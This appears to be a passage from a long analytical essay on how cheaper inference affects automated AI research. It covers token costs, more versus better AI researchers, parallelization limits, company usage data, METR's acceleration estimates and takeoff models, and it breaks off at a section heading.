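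### When only tokens get cheaper

Suppose a research project costs $100, of which $80 pays for experiments and $20 for tokens. This split is within the range METR found in its speedrun tests. If a tenfold improvement in runtime efficiency makes tokens ten times cheaper but leaves the price of experiments unchanged, the project costs $80 + $2 = $82, a reduction of only 18%.

The result depends heavily on the split between tokens and experiments. If experiments account for only $20 of the $100, as they might in work on fast kernels, the same fall in token prices cuts the total to $28. The arithmetic is similar for a company with a fixed stock of chips, which has to divide them between running models and running experiments.

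The company can also choose how to use the saving. With its original $100, it can run 22% more experiments with as much thought put into each as before, or run the same number and use ten times as many tokens on each. The second option is better if the extra thinking raises the average value of an experiment by more than 22%. For a project in which 3% of ideas work, that means raising the success rate to about 3.7%. This is a modest increase, but it is unclear from the evidence on research judgement whether longer reasoning alone can achieve it.

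### Getting more from each experiment

The 18% figure assumes that a company keeps testing every idea. The company could instead use some of the cheap tokens to predict which ideas are worth testing, as Foster and colleagues' research agent did when it chose among candidate programs.

Suppose that 3% of ideas work, and that each costs $1 in tokens to write and $4 to test. On average, the company needs 33 ideas to find one that works. Now suppose a model can screen each idea for another $1 in tokens, and that it passes 80% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad ones. The company needs 42 ideas to find a good one, because the screening rejects some of them, but it runs only 17 tests. The cost of each success is then:

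| | Tokens at the old price | Tokens at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Test every idea | $167 | $137 |
| Screen the ideas first | $152 | $77 |

At the old token price, screening saves barely more than it costs. When tokens are cheap, it cuts the cost of a success almost in half, raising the total saving from cheaper tokens from 18% to 54%. The error rates are invented, and a worse forecaster would save less. One that passed good and bad ideas equally often would save nothing at any token price.

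Fortune (2026) reports a dispute about autoresearch that depends on the same point. Critics compared it to AutoML, an older set of methods that also tries out changes to a model automatically. AutoML usually chooses changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas Karpathy's agent can read research papers and form hypotheses. If those hypotheses are better than random changes, the agent needs fewer experiments to find an improvement.

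Companies can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate. Suppose a new method reduces the compute needed for training by 4% in a run of 10^20 operations, by 3% at 10^21 and by 2% at 10^22. The three runs would cost about $23,000 at the prices above, and the trend suggests that the benefit will vanish at around 10^24. The company can then skip a $2 million test at that scale, which would probably fail. Karpathy's result is a weak example of successful transfer because the larger model was still very small by commercial standards.

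Small tests work badly for ideas whose value appears only at large scale. If a method does nothing below 10^24 operations, it will fail every small test, however often the tests are repeated. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas worked on larger models or other data, and they warn that the gains may not carry over. A company that relies on small tests may therefore make rapid progress on improvements that are visible at small scale while missing those that appear only at large scale.

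The experiments may get cheaper too. Reinforcement learning and most evaluations of finished models consist largely of inference. If half of the $80 for experiments pays for running models, a tenfold gain in runtime efficiency cuts that half from $40 to $4, and the whole project costs $46 instead of $82. Better training methods and faster kernels also make each experiment cheaper. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini is a small example. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool for designing the company's chips.

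These savings apply only to experiments of a fixed size. If a company uses its efficiency gains to train more capable models with the same chips, an experiment that needs 1% as much compute as the latest training run will take as many chip-hours as before.

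## More researchers or better researchers

When tokens get cheaper, a company can use the savings to run more automated researchers or to let its existing ones think longer. The better choice depends on what another researcher would contribute.

### What a day's tokens can buy

The workforce estimate by Chan and colleagues shows the size of the trade-off. They divided OpenAI's 10^13 tokens a day by 5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day to get 20 million researcher-days of work every day. If better work takes 100 times as many tokens, the same budget gives

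10^13 / (5 × 10^7) = 2 × 10^5

or 200,000. Both figures are far above the thousands of people who now do research at frontier companies.

A hundredfold increase in tokens per task is realistic. The figure of 5 × 10^5 tokens comes from agents' runs on METR's RE-Bench, which dates from 2024. AISI has since given agents 50 million tokens for a single cybersecurity task, 100 times as many.

Chan and colleagues took their method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which compares the number of tokens AI systems process in a day with the number a person processes by reading, thinking and writing. Epoch's estimate was about 7 million workers, but only for tasks that AI systems could already do, because token counts don't measure whether a model can do a task.

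### Copies, speed and quality

Fewer than 20 million copies could do 20 million researcher-days of work a day. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run each wrote about 41 tokens a second, or 3.5 million a day. At that speed, 10^13 tokens a day would keep about 2.8 million copies running, each doing about seven researcher-days of work a day.

If a day's work takes 100 times as many tokens, one of these copies needs two weeks to do it. To match human pace, the company would have to run about 14 token streams in parallel and combine them, which is possible only if the thinking can be split up.

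More copies, faster copies and better copies of an AI researcher are different gains, but a count of "researcher equivalents" combines them into one number. Extra copies let a company work on more things at once, and faster copies finish a sequence of dependent steps sooner. Better copies choose better steps or solve problems that the old ones could not.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a guess at how a company might divide its gains once AI systems match top human researchers. For each tenfold increase in effective compute from better algorithms, the company would get three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better. In a profession of two million people, an improvement of one standard deviation would move the person ranked about 50,000th to about 2,700th.

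The figure for quality is a guess based largely on how much successive models improved on exams and programming contests, and Redwood Research attaches "huge error bars" to it. It covers better training as well as cheaper inference. Redwood also notes that some work gains a lot from extra workers and little from extra intelligence, which is a reason not to put everything into quality.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* changes all three at once. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing, 10 million chip-years:

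| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a frontier AI company | A frontier AI company's usual mix | The world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. The argument is that anyone who expects SlowCorp to get much less done than NormalCorp should also expect AutomatedCorp to get much more done. The author's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

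The comparison can't show which of the three changes matters most, but the author discounts the benefit of extra headcount and not that of faster thinking. The discount is roughly equivalent to setting λ, the exponent on research effort, at 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 people and at 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. The fivefold increase in headcount then speeds up progress 3.1-fold, and the fiftyfold increase speeds it up only another 3.2-fold.

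### Copies of Ava, a hundred Einsteins and a crowd

In an online discussion of the paper behind *Rebooting the singularity*, written with Tom Davidson of Forethought, one of its co-authors asked whether a company that could duplicate a talented researcher, called Ava, would do better to make copies or to hire more people. The copies would start with no ideas or training beyond Ava's, but Ava and the copies could all learn new skills and think of new ideas. Ordinary hiring draws on a limited pool of talent, so each extra engineer tends to be worse than the last.

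A critic replied that a few Avas would add output roughly in proportion to their number, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots. Both points can be true, because copying Ava avoids the drop in average quality that comes with hiring but also removes variety.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, makes a stronger version of the critic's point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

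Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose Einstein would consider the right approach to 60% of the open problems in a field and Bohr, independently, to 40%. A hundred identical Einsteins can solve at most 60% of the problems. Einstein and Bohr together can solve up to 76%, because both miss the right approach only 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). Making Einstein think for longer helps only if it leads him to new approaches. If it raises his 60% to 76%, he can solve as many problems alone as the pair can.

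A company can also pay to make copies more varied. Trammell notes that copies of a current model have highly correlated biases, but expects further training to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, giving each agent a different research direction was enough to improve the agents' performance.

The other thought experiment compares many mediocre researchers with one genius. Chan and colleagues point out that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace the genius, gains in capability add more to research effort than their model assumes. How many it would take depends heavily on how soon mistakes are found.

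Suppose a project requires ten correct decisions in a row. A strong researcher makes each one correctly half the time, and a weak researcher 10% of the time. If nobody can tell whether the project is working until the end, the strong researcher succeeds in about one attempt in a thousand and the weak one in one attempt in ten billion. It would take nearly ten million weak researchers to match one strong researcher. But if a test reveals each mistake immediately, the strong researcher needs about 20 tries in all and the weak one about 100, so five weak researchers are enough.

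Having more researchers is therefore more valuable when their ideas can be tested quickly, as in kernel tuning, where a test takes a minute. A company choosing a research programme, which may take months to show results, has much more reason to want one much better researcher.

### A ceiling on useful copies

Standard growth models have no limit on how many researchers a company can use. Doubling their number always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether it rises from 100 to 200 or from 20 million to 40 million. Trammell finds this implausible. Two identical factories produce twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. More researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results.

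Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. Effective research input is then whichever is scarcer:

E = min(R, P)

Here R is raw research input and P is the amount of that input that the company can divide, coordinate and recombine. If R is 20 million researchers and P is 200,000, the other 19.8 million add nothing.

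Part of the limit comes from work that has to happen in order. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some computational problems are also inherently serial, and cites Amdahl's law, under which the serial part of a job limits how much parallel work can speed it up.

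If a project involves 100 days of work and ten of them must happen in sequence, 90 copies of an AI researcher sharing the rest would finish it in 11 days. Ten times as many copies would take 10.1 days, saving less than a day. Copies that think twice as fast would halve the whole time if the serial part consists of thinking. If the serial part is a training run, only faster hardware or a shorter run will help.

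The rest of the limit comes from coordination. Researchers have to avoid duplicate plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Trammell expects AI researchers to do this much better than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. Automation could therefore cause a large one-time jump in P, but if the number of researchers keeps growing quickly, it may still catch up with P.

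Trammell distinguishes three cases, depending on how fast parallelization technology (P) improves. If it improves at least as fast as research input grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly, but still fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research, an intelligence explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

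Forethought's example of AIs that write papers can show the difference. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AIs but requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last one, and the first doubling takes two months. Now add the condition that the company can use only as many AIs as it can coordinate:

| Growth in usable AIs with each doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
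|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 75% | 7.5 months |
| 1.7-fold | 88% | 12 months |
| 1.5-fold | 100% | 20 months |

If there is a strict ceiling on the number of useful researchers, any researchers beyond it would add nothing, so the company can use their tokens to let the others think longer. With R at 20 million and P at 200,000, it could spend 100 times as many tokens on each researcher and still run all 200,000 useful ones. Once the number of researchers falls below the ceiling, longer thinking uses tokens that could have run more useful researchers.

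Better researchers may also need fewer rounds of work. If an ordinary researcher needs five successive experiments to solve a problem and a better one needs three, adding more ordinary researchers would not save the same time. In Epoch AI's conversation *Economics of AI*, Trammell says that instead of two, three or four employees, a company could run "fully integrated minds" two, three or four times bigger, which might reduce the penalty for dividing up the work.

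The ceiling is an argument for quality only if extra thinking improves the researchers. It is also unlikely to be so abrupt in practice, because the next researcher after the 200,000th would probably add a little. A company can also raise P by putting some of its research effort into coordination.

### When each is the better purchase

A company has the most reason to add researchers when it has many separate problems. One group can speed up kernels while another cleans training data and a third looks for errors in evaluations, and none of them has to wait for the others. If 200,000 researchers are split evenly among 1,000 unrelated projects, only 200 have to coordinate on each project. With more researchers, a company can also try several approaches when nobody can predict which will work.

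A shortage of experiments favours better researchers over more researchers. NormalCorp has 2,500 chip-years for each year of work by one researcher. AutomatedCorp has only one chip-year, because the same number of chips serves 50 times as many researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast. If it ran 2,000 researchers at that speed instead, it would have 100 chip-years for each year of work. With only one, its researchers will produce far more ideas than they can test, so choosing experiments better is worth more than generating more ideas.

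*AutoScientists* (2026), which describes self-organizing teams of agents for scientific experiments, recommends using only as many agents as it takes to keep the available experimental compute in use. It lists duplicate proposals, rediscovered dead ends, and increasing communication without new best results as signs that a team is too large.

Some problems also require researchers above a certain quality. If no copy can think of the required idea, adding copies won't help. Longer thinking may not improve research judgement much, since extra reasoning improved predictions about research only slightly, while access to past results improved them a great deal. A company might raise quality more by giving each automated researcher a few thousand old experiments to read, which also takes inference compute.

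### The exchange rate in experiments with teams

The most direct comparison of the two uses of tokens comes from the AI company General Reasoning. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as an organization, with one copy acting as chief executive and hiring up to eight others, who share files and a message board. They compared this team with a single agent, with a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team, and with eight separate attempts from which the same model chose one. The table gives four of the benchmarks, in per cent:

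| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, same tokens as the team | Eight separate attempts | Team with up to eight hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| BrowseComp (searching for facts) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, hard tasks (software) | 27.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

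The best approach depended on the task. Separate attempts did best on search tasks, where at least one of the eight attempts often succeeded and the model could pick it out. The team did best on professional work that it could divide. On the software tasks, one long attempt beat the team of eight, though a team with only two hires scored 35.3%.

On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, the single agent given as many tokens as the team achieved about four-fifths of the combined gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from using more tokens, not from working as a team. The team's main advantage was that it finished in about a third of the time, which may be reason enough for a company in a hurry to prefer it.

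Zarov and colleagues also show that models can learn to coordinate. Their model scored 3.6 points higher on average as a team of eight than alone. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model without practice in such teams, scored 2.7 points lower as a team, although the cause may have been trouble with unfamiliar software. In Trammell's terms, training in teamwork can raise P.

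*Agensh* (2026) reports results for much larger teams. With the same model and a six-hour limit, agents tried to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, the version from 128 agents passed 50.9%, and the version from 1,024 agents passed 55.1%. Each doubling up to 128 agents added about 2.4 percentage points on average, and each doubling after that added about 1.4.

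The same experiment gives a rough value for λ. Eight agents passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, and 128 agents did so by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which implies an exponent of log 3/log 16, or about 0.4. The checks were far apart and pandoc is a single task with a ready-made test suite, so the true value for AI research could be quite different.

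There are fewer results on AI research itself, and they show less benefit from adding agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat one on three tasks out of four, with a 21% higher score on one of them. On the fourth task, training a small language model, they brought no gain. Dividing the work well can help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that agents with specialized roles who shared their results found kernels that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those found by agents working independently. Sharing without specialized roles did worse, and the paper warns that indiscriminate sharing can make a team settle on one approach too early.

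*AIRA_2* (2026) proposes a formula for dividing a budget between more agents and more time. Performance P (a percentage here, not parallelization technology) from N agents working for time t is

P = 100 · g/(g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

and α, β and γ are constants fitted to data. If β is 1, going from 10 agents to 100 nearly doubles g, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only half. Time has the same kind of diminishing returns. The team chose the formula partly because it has these properties, so the formula alone is not evidence for them.

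None of this gives a reliable rate for trading the number of researchers against their quality, but a value for λ does show how much quality would have to improve to make up for having fewer researchers. With λ at 0.4, a company that goes from 20 million researchers to 200,000 slows its progress by a factor of 100^0.4, or about 6.3. If better thinking speeds up the whole programme directly, as faster thinking would, the remaining researchers have to be about 6.3 times as productive to make up for the loss. With λ at 1, they have to be 100 times as productive.

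The first figure might be achievable. AISI's results imply that 100 times the tokens let an agent finish cybersecurity tasks that are 16 to 20 times as long, although finishing longer tasks does not necessarily mean getting that much more research done. But if a better researcher is only equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, with the same diminishing returns as a group of that size, the break-even point is 100 whatever the value of λ. Which description is right matters as much as the value of λ, and no published experiment has settled the question.

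### An experiment on populations of agents

Trammell proposes a test that could supply some of the missing numbers. Researchers would give larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. They could see at what population size extra agents start to mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination software changes that size.

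A large team's progress may slow because it wastes effort or because it has used up the easy improvements. If every population starts from the same program and has the same fixed number of days, researchers can compare how far each one gets. They would still have to allow for larger teams reaching harder improvements sooner.

*Agensh* comes close to this design, but its agents were copying existing software, and each population used more tokens than the last. To compare the number of agents with their quality, researchers would also have to hold total tokens fixed. With a billion tokens and five days, they could run 10,000 agents with 100,000 tokens each, 1,000 agents with a million each, or 100 agents with ten million each. Every population would get the same chips for experiments, and the researchers would rerun the final programs to remove lucky results.

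They could then repeat the test with ten billion tokens. The company would do better to use the extra tokens to run more agents if the best number rose from 1,000 to 10,000, and to let each agent think ten times as much if it stayed at 1,000.

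## How AI companies spend inference compute on their own research

AI companies already run far more agents on research than any published experiment has, because their staff use them every day. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on this use, and METR examined Anthropic's internal records.

### OpenAI's usage figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization used more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, and the user at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These amounts are usage at public prices, not what OpenAI itself paid, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026).

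The average was well above the median. If the top tenth used at least $7,000 each and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average was at least $940. A researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed in its speedrun study.

Spending is the product of four things:

spending = agents × hours per agent × tokens per hour × price per token

OpenAI published only the total, so the recent jump is hard to interpret. Willison describes a chart in which the median rose from about $150 a day in June and July to about $600 by late August, and guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The increase could mean that the new model's tokens were four times the price and people worked as before, or that the price was the same and each researcher used four times as many tokens.

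Other measures don't include price. OpenAI reports the growth in output tokens in a separate account of how its staff use agents, and Anthropic has estimated how much work its AI systems do on their own.

| Measure | Change in 2026 | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by OpenAI's median researcher | About $150 a day in June and July, $600 in late August | More agents, longer work, costlier models or any mixture |
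| Output tokens of OpenAI's median active research user | 56 times higher in June than in November 2025 | More agents, longer work or models that write more |
| Total agent runtime in OpenAI's research organization | Below total human working time before June, 3.1 times as high by mid-August | More agents or longer work |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did on its own | 1% in March, 26% in August | Any of these, or better models |

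The token figure implies a doubling about every five weeks, from a low base.

A runtime of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is about 25 agent-hours. One agent working around the clock or six agents working about four hours each would produce that total. OpenAI says that more researchers now run four or more agents at once and delegate longer tasks, so both changes contributed to the runtime, but the published figures don't show how much each did.

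Anthropic's percentage could rise without people doing any less work. Suppose people did 99 units of work in March and AI did one. If people still did 99 units in August and AI did 35, the AI share would rise from 1% to 26%. The percentage doesn't show whether the extra 34 units came from more agents or from more thinking by each agent.

OpenAI also sorted agents' tokens by type of work. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since, as have technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction. OpenAI is therefore spending very little of this inference on deciding what to study, where research judgement matters most. (A good decision may not need many tokens, so a small share of tokens doesn't mean a small share of the value.)

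### Tokens are an input

OpenAI measured how long its agents ran. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the resulting figure as "more than three days of research output" for each human day. But runtime doesn't measure output, because an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds as much runtime as one that spends eight hours fixing it.

Extra tokens can also make the work worse, as may have happened with one agent on PostTrainBench. And people may use tokens for show. The News International reports that Amazon and Meta shut down internal leaderboards of AI use after a backlash against "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible to climb the rankings.

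Success rates are closer to a measure of research done. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By July the agents had newer models and used more tokens, and either could have caused the rise.

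The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had grown significantly too, so researchers could have run more experiments even without better agents.

Doing more work doesn't produce proportionally more value. When METR (2026) surveyed technical staff about AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

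One reason is that coding is only part of research. A discussion of an analysis of Anthropic's code output by Kwa, a METR researcher, gives an extreme example. Suppose researchers spend half of an eight-hour day on coding and half on other work, and every result needs both in fixed proportion. If coding becomes instantaneous, they can spend all eight hours on the other work and produce twice as many results. If code output rises much more than twofold, either the other work has also sped up or much of the extra code contributes nothing.

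### METR's assessment of Anthropic

How fast a company's models improve is a better measure of its research output. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing data on models, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

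The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

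Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August, its public report said that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research. The private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold in July.

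METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

The 80% covers every way in which AI helps, including more agents, faster agents, better-trained models and longer reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large the combined effect on research labour would have to be:

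1. Model capability depends on training compute and on algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute does not speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that range, or four- to ninefold.
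3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure is tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain of about 12-fold. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. If λ is 0.4, the rough value from the pandoc experiment, matching a tenfold gain would take about 316 times as many ordinary researchers. But a company with enough compute could run that many agents, so even a tenfold gain could have come from more agents rather than better ones.

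The AECI trend may also depend on how many tokens the models could use during testing. AISI found that time horizons on cybersecurity tasks grew faster when models had larger token budgets. Faster growth in benchmark scores can therefore come from models using inference better during the test as well as from faster research beforehand. Scores at several fixed budgets would help separate these two causes.

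### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should track pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning, and it excludes longer reasoning by the model being tested. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 60%, the loss is 0.51.

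METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

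The flat stretch shows that models can improve a lot without a better base model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. But o3 also reasons at length before it answers, so the comparison combines better training with more inference, as Ord's comparison of two versions of Sonnet did.

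The steep stretch shows that base models have since improved quickly, and the models' own longer reasoning can't explain this improvement. Inference could still have contributed indirectly, if agents helped researchers find better training methods. But loss would have fallen the same way if people had found those methods unaided, or if OpenAI had trained with more compute.

The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small. With GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could distort the flat part of the curve but would not explain a break in 2026.

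In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it does not reflect the stage at which models learn to reason and write code.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

OpenAI's sudden improvement may be delayed progress. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of compute available. If the fall in loss between February and November 2026 were spread evenly over those nine months and the two years before them, the decline would be about 0.06 a year, which is under three times the old rate instead of seven times.

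*nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier acceleration, because coding agents weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's speedup may therefore have come from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, as OpenAI's did a year earlier.

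On this account, inference matters because the new models can use more of it, whether or not agents have sped up research. One of Epoch AI's four measures of progress showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. That measure uses a benchmark that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this was because reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions, but these limits also give a model less opportunity to benefit from extra compute.

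A single unusually good model could also change the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits quite well, but a jump alone does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the data on public models could support that explanation, but the data on unreleased models that METR included rule it out.

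The explanation that bears most directly on takeoff models is an increase in experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but research also uses compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do, the company has good reason to double its R&D compute so that researchers can test their extra ideas. Labour alone would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.46 and compute alone by 1.37, for a combined factor of 2. Labour accounts for 55% of the combined speedup, so METR's 80% splits into 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

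This argument infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, without a record of what it actually did. Moving compute may be feasible, at least within research. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the number of chips assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. But if Anthropic added experiments only because AI had made them worth running, AI still indirectly caused the increase. Tadepalli's split measures how much each input contributed to the acceleration, not what started it.

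Extra staff are a less likely explanation. Cotra assumes that Anthropic's workforce kept growing at about the same rate as before, and even large increases in headcount bring diminishing returns.

### Records that would separate the channels

METR researchers who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* think the most uncertain link in their model is how more capable AI models affect algorithmic progress. Their paper lists data that companies could release. Three kinds of record would help show how much of this effect comes from each agent doing better work.

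One measure is the number of tokens per completed project, along with the number of agents, their hours and the model they used. If a company goes from 100 projects a month at a billion tokens each to 200 at five billion each, its token use rises tenfold, because it does twice as many projects and uses five times as many tokens on each. The company would have to compare projects of similar difficulty, because a larger project uses more tokens even if the agents use no more on each part of it.

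Companies could also report success by token budget. OpenAI already groups tasks by difficulty and records how often people intervene. It could assign similar tasks at random to budgets of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, using the same model each time. If larger budgets raised success on four- to eight-hour tasks or reduced how often people had to intervene, extra inference would be improving quality. If neither changed, the improvement between January and July must have come mostly from better models or better software around them.

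The last is the monthly division of spending among staff, experiments and inference. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew no faster than before, Tadepalli's explanation fails. If it grew as fast as the output of AI-assisted researchers, a much smaller gain in labour than Cotra's tenfold would account for the acceleration. Under Cotra's assumptions, algorithms can improve three times as fast with nine times the labour and the usual growth in experiments, or with three times the labour and three times the experiments.

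## How existing takeoff models treat cheaper inference

Until companies release such records, forecasts of automated research depend on what modellers assume about cheaper inference. If new software made inference ten times as efficient but training no cheaper, the number of automated researchers would rise tenfold in some takeoff models. In others, a general measure of software quality would rise, or nothing would change. Hardly any models allow for each automated researcher doing better work by thinking for longer.

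### Software as a single quantity

Tom Davidson published an influential early takeoff model in 2023 while working for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, describes AI capabilities as rising continuously with training compute and with work on algorithms.

Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as developers train it with more compute. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project presents its own newer model, Davidson estimated how much more training compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of the tasks to doing all of them. Davidson assumed that 10^36 training operations would be enough for AI to do every task with the algorithms of the time.

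Better algorithms enter the model through one equation:

effective compute = software × physical compute

If software improves tenfold, a company needs only 10^35 physical operations to train the system that used to take 10^36.

The model has separate compute requirements for training a system and running it. With the default settings, training takes about 10^13 times as much compute as running one copy for a working year of 2,000 hours. The model counts compute for running AI workers and compute for experiments as separate inputs to research.

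Training and running AI have separate compute requirements, but Davidson represents all algorithmic progress as more effective compute per unit of physical compute. The model therefore has no obvious way to represent a discovery that reduces only the compute needed for inference. A modeller who leaves the discovery out omits the extra AI workers it makes possible, and one who counts it as a general software gain also reduces the compute needed for training.

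Davidson's model has a setting for trading training compute for runtime compute. At an exchange rate of 1, a system trained with 10^35 operations could match one trained with 10^36 if it used ten times as much compute on each task. Cheaper inference would bring automation forward, because companies could afford the extra runtime compute sooner. But each task in the model is either automated or not, so once AI can do a task, more runtime compute doesn't improve the result.

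A commenter on the work objected that this kind of model could not capture chain-of-thought reasoning. Measures of algorithmic efficiency track how much less compute a system needs to match earlier performance, whereas prompting a system to reason step by step changes the kind of text it produces. The objection matters more now that developers train models to reason.

### Efficiency, capability and r

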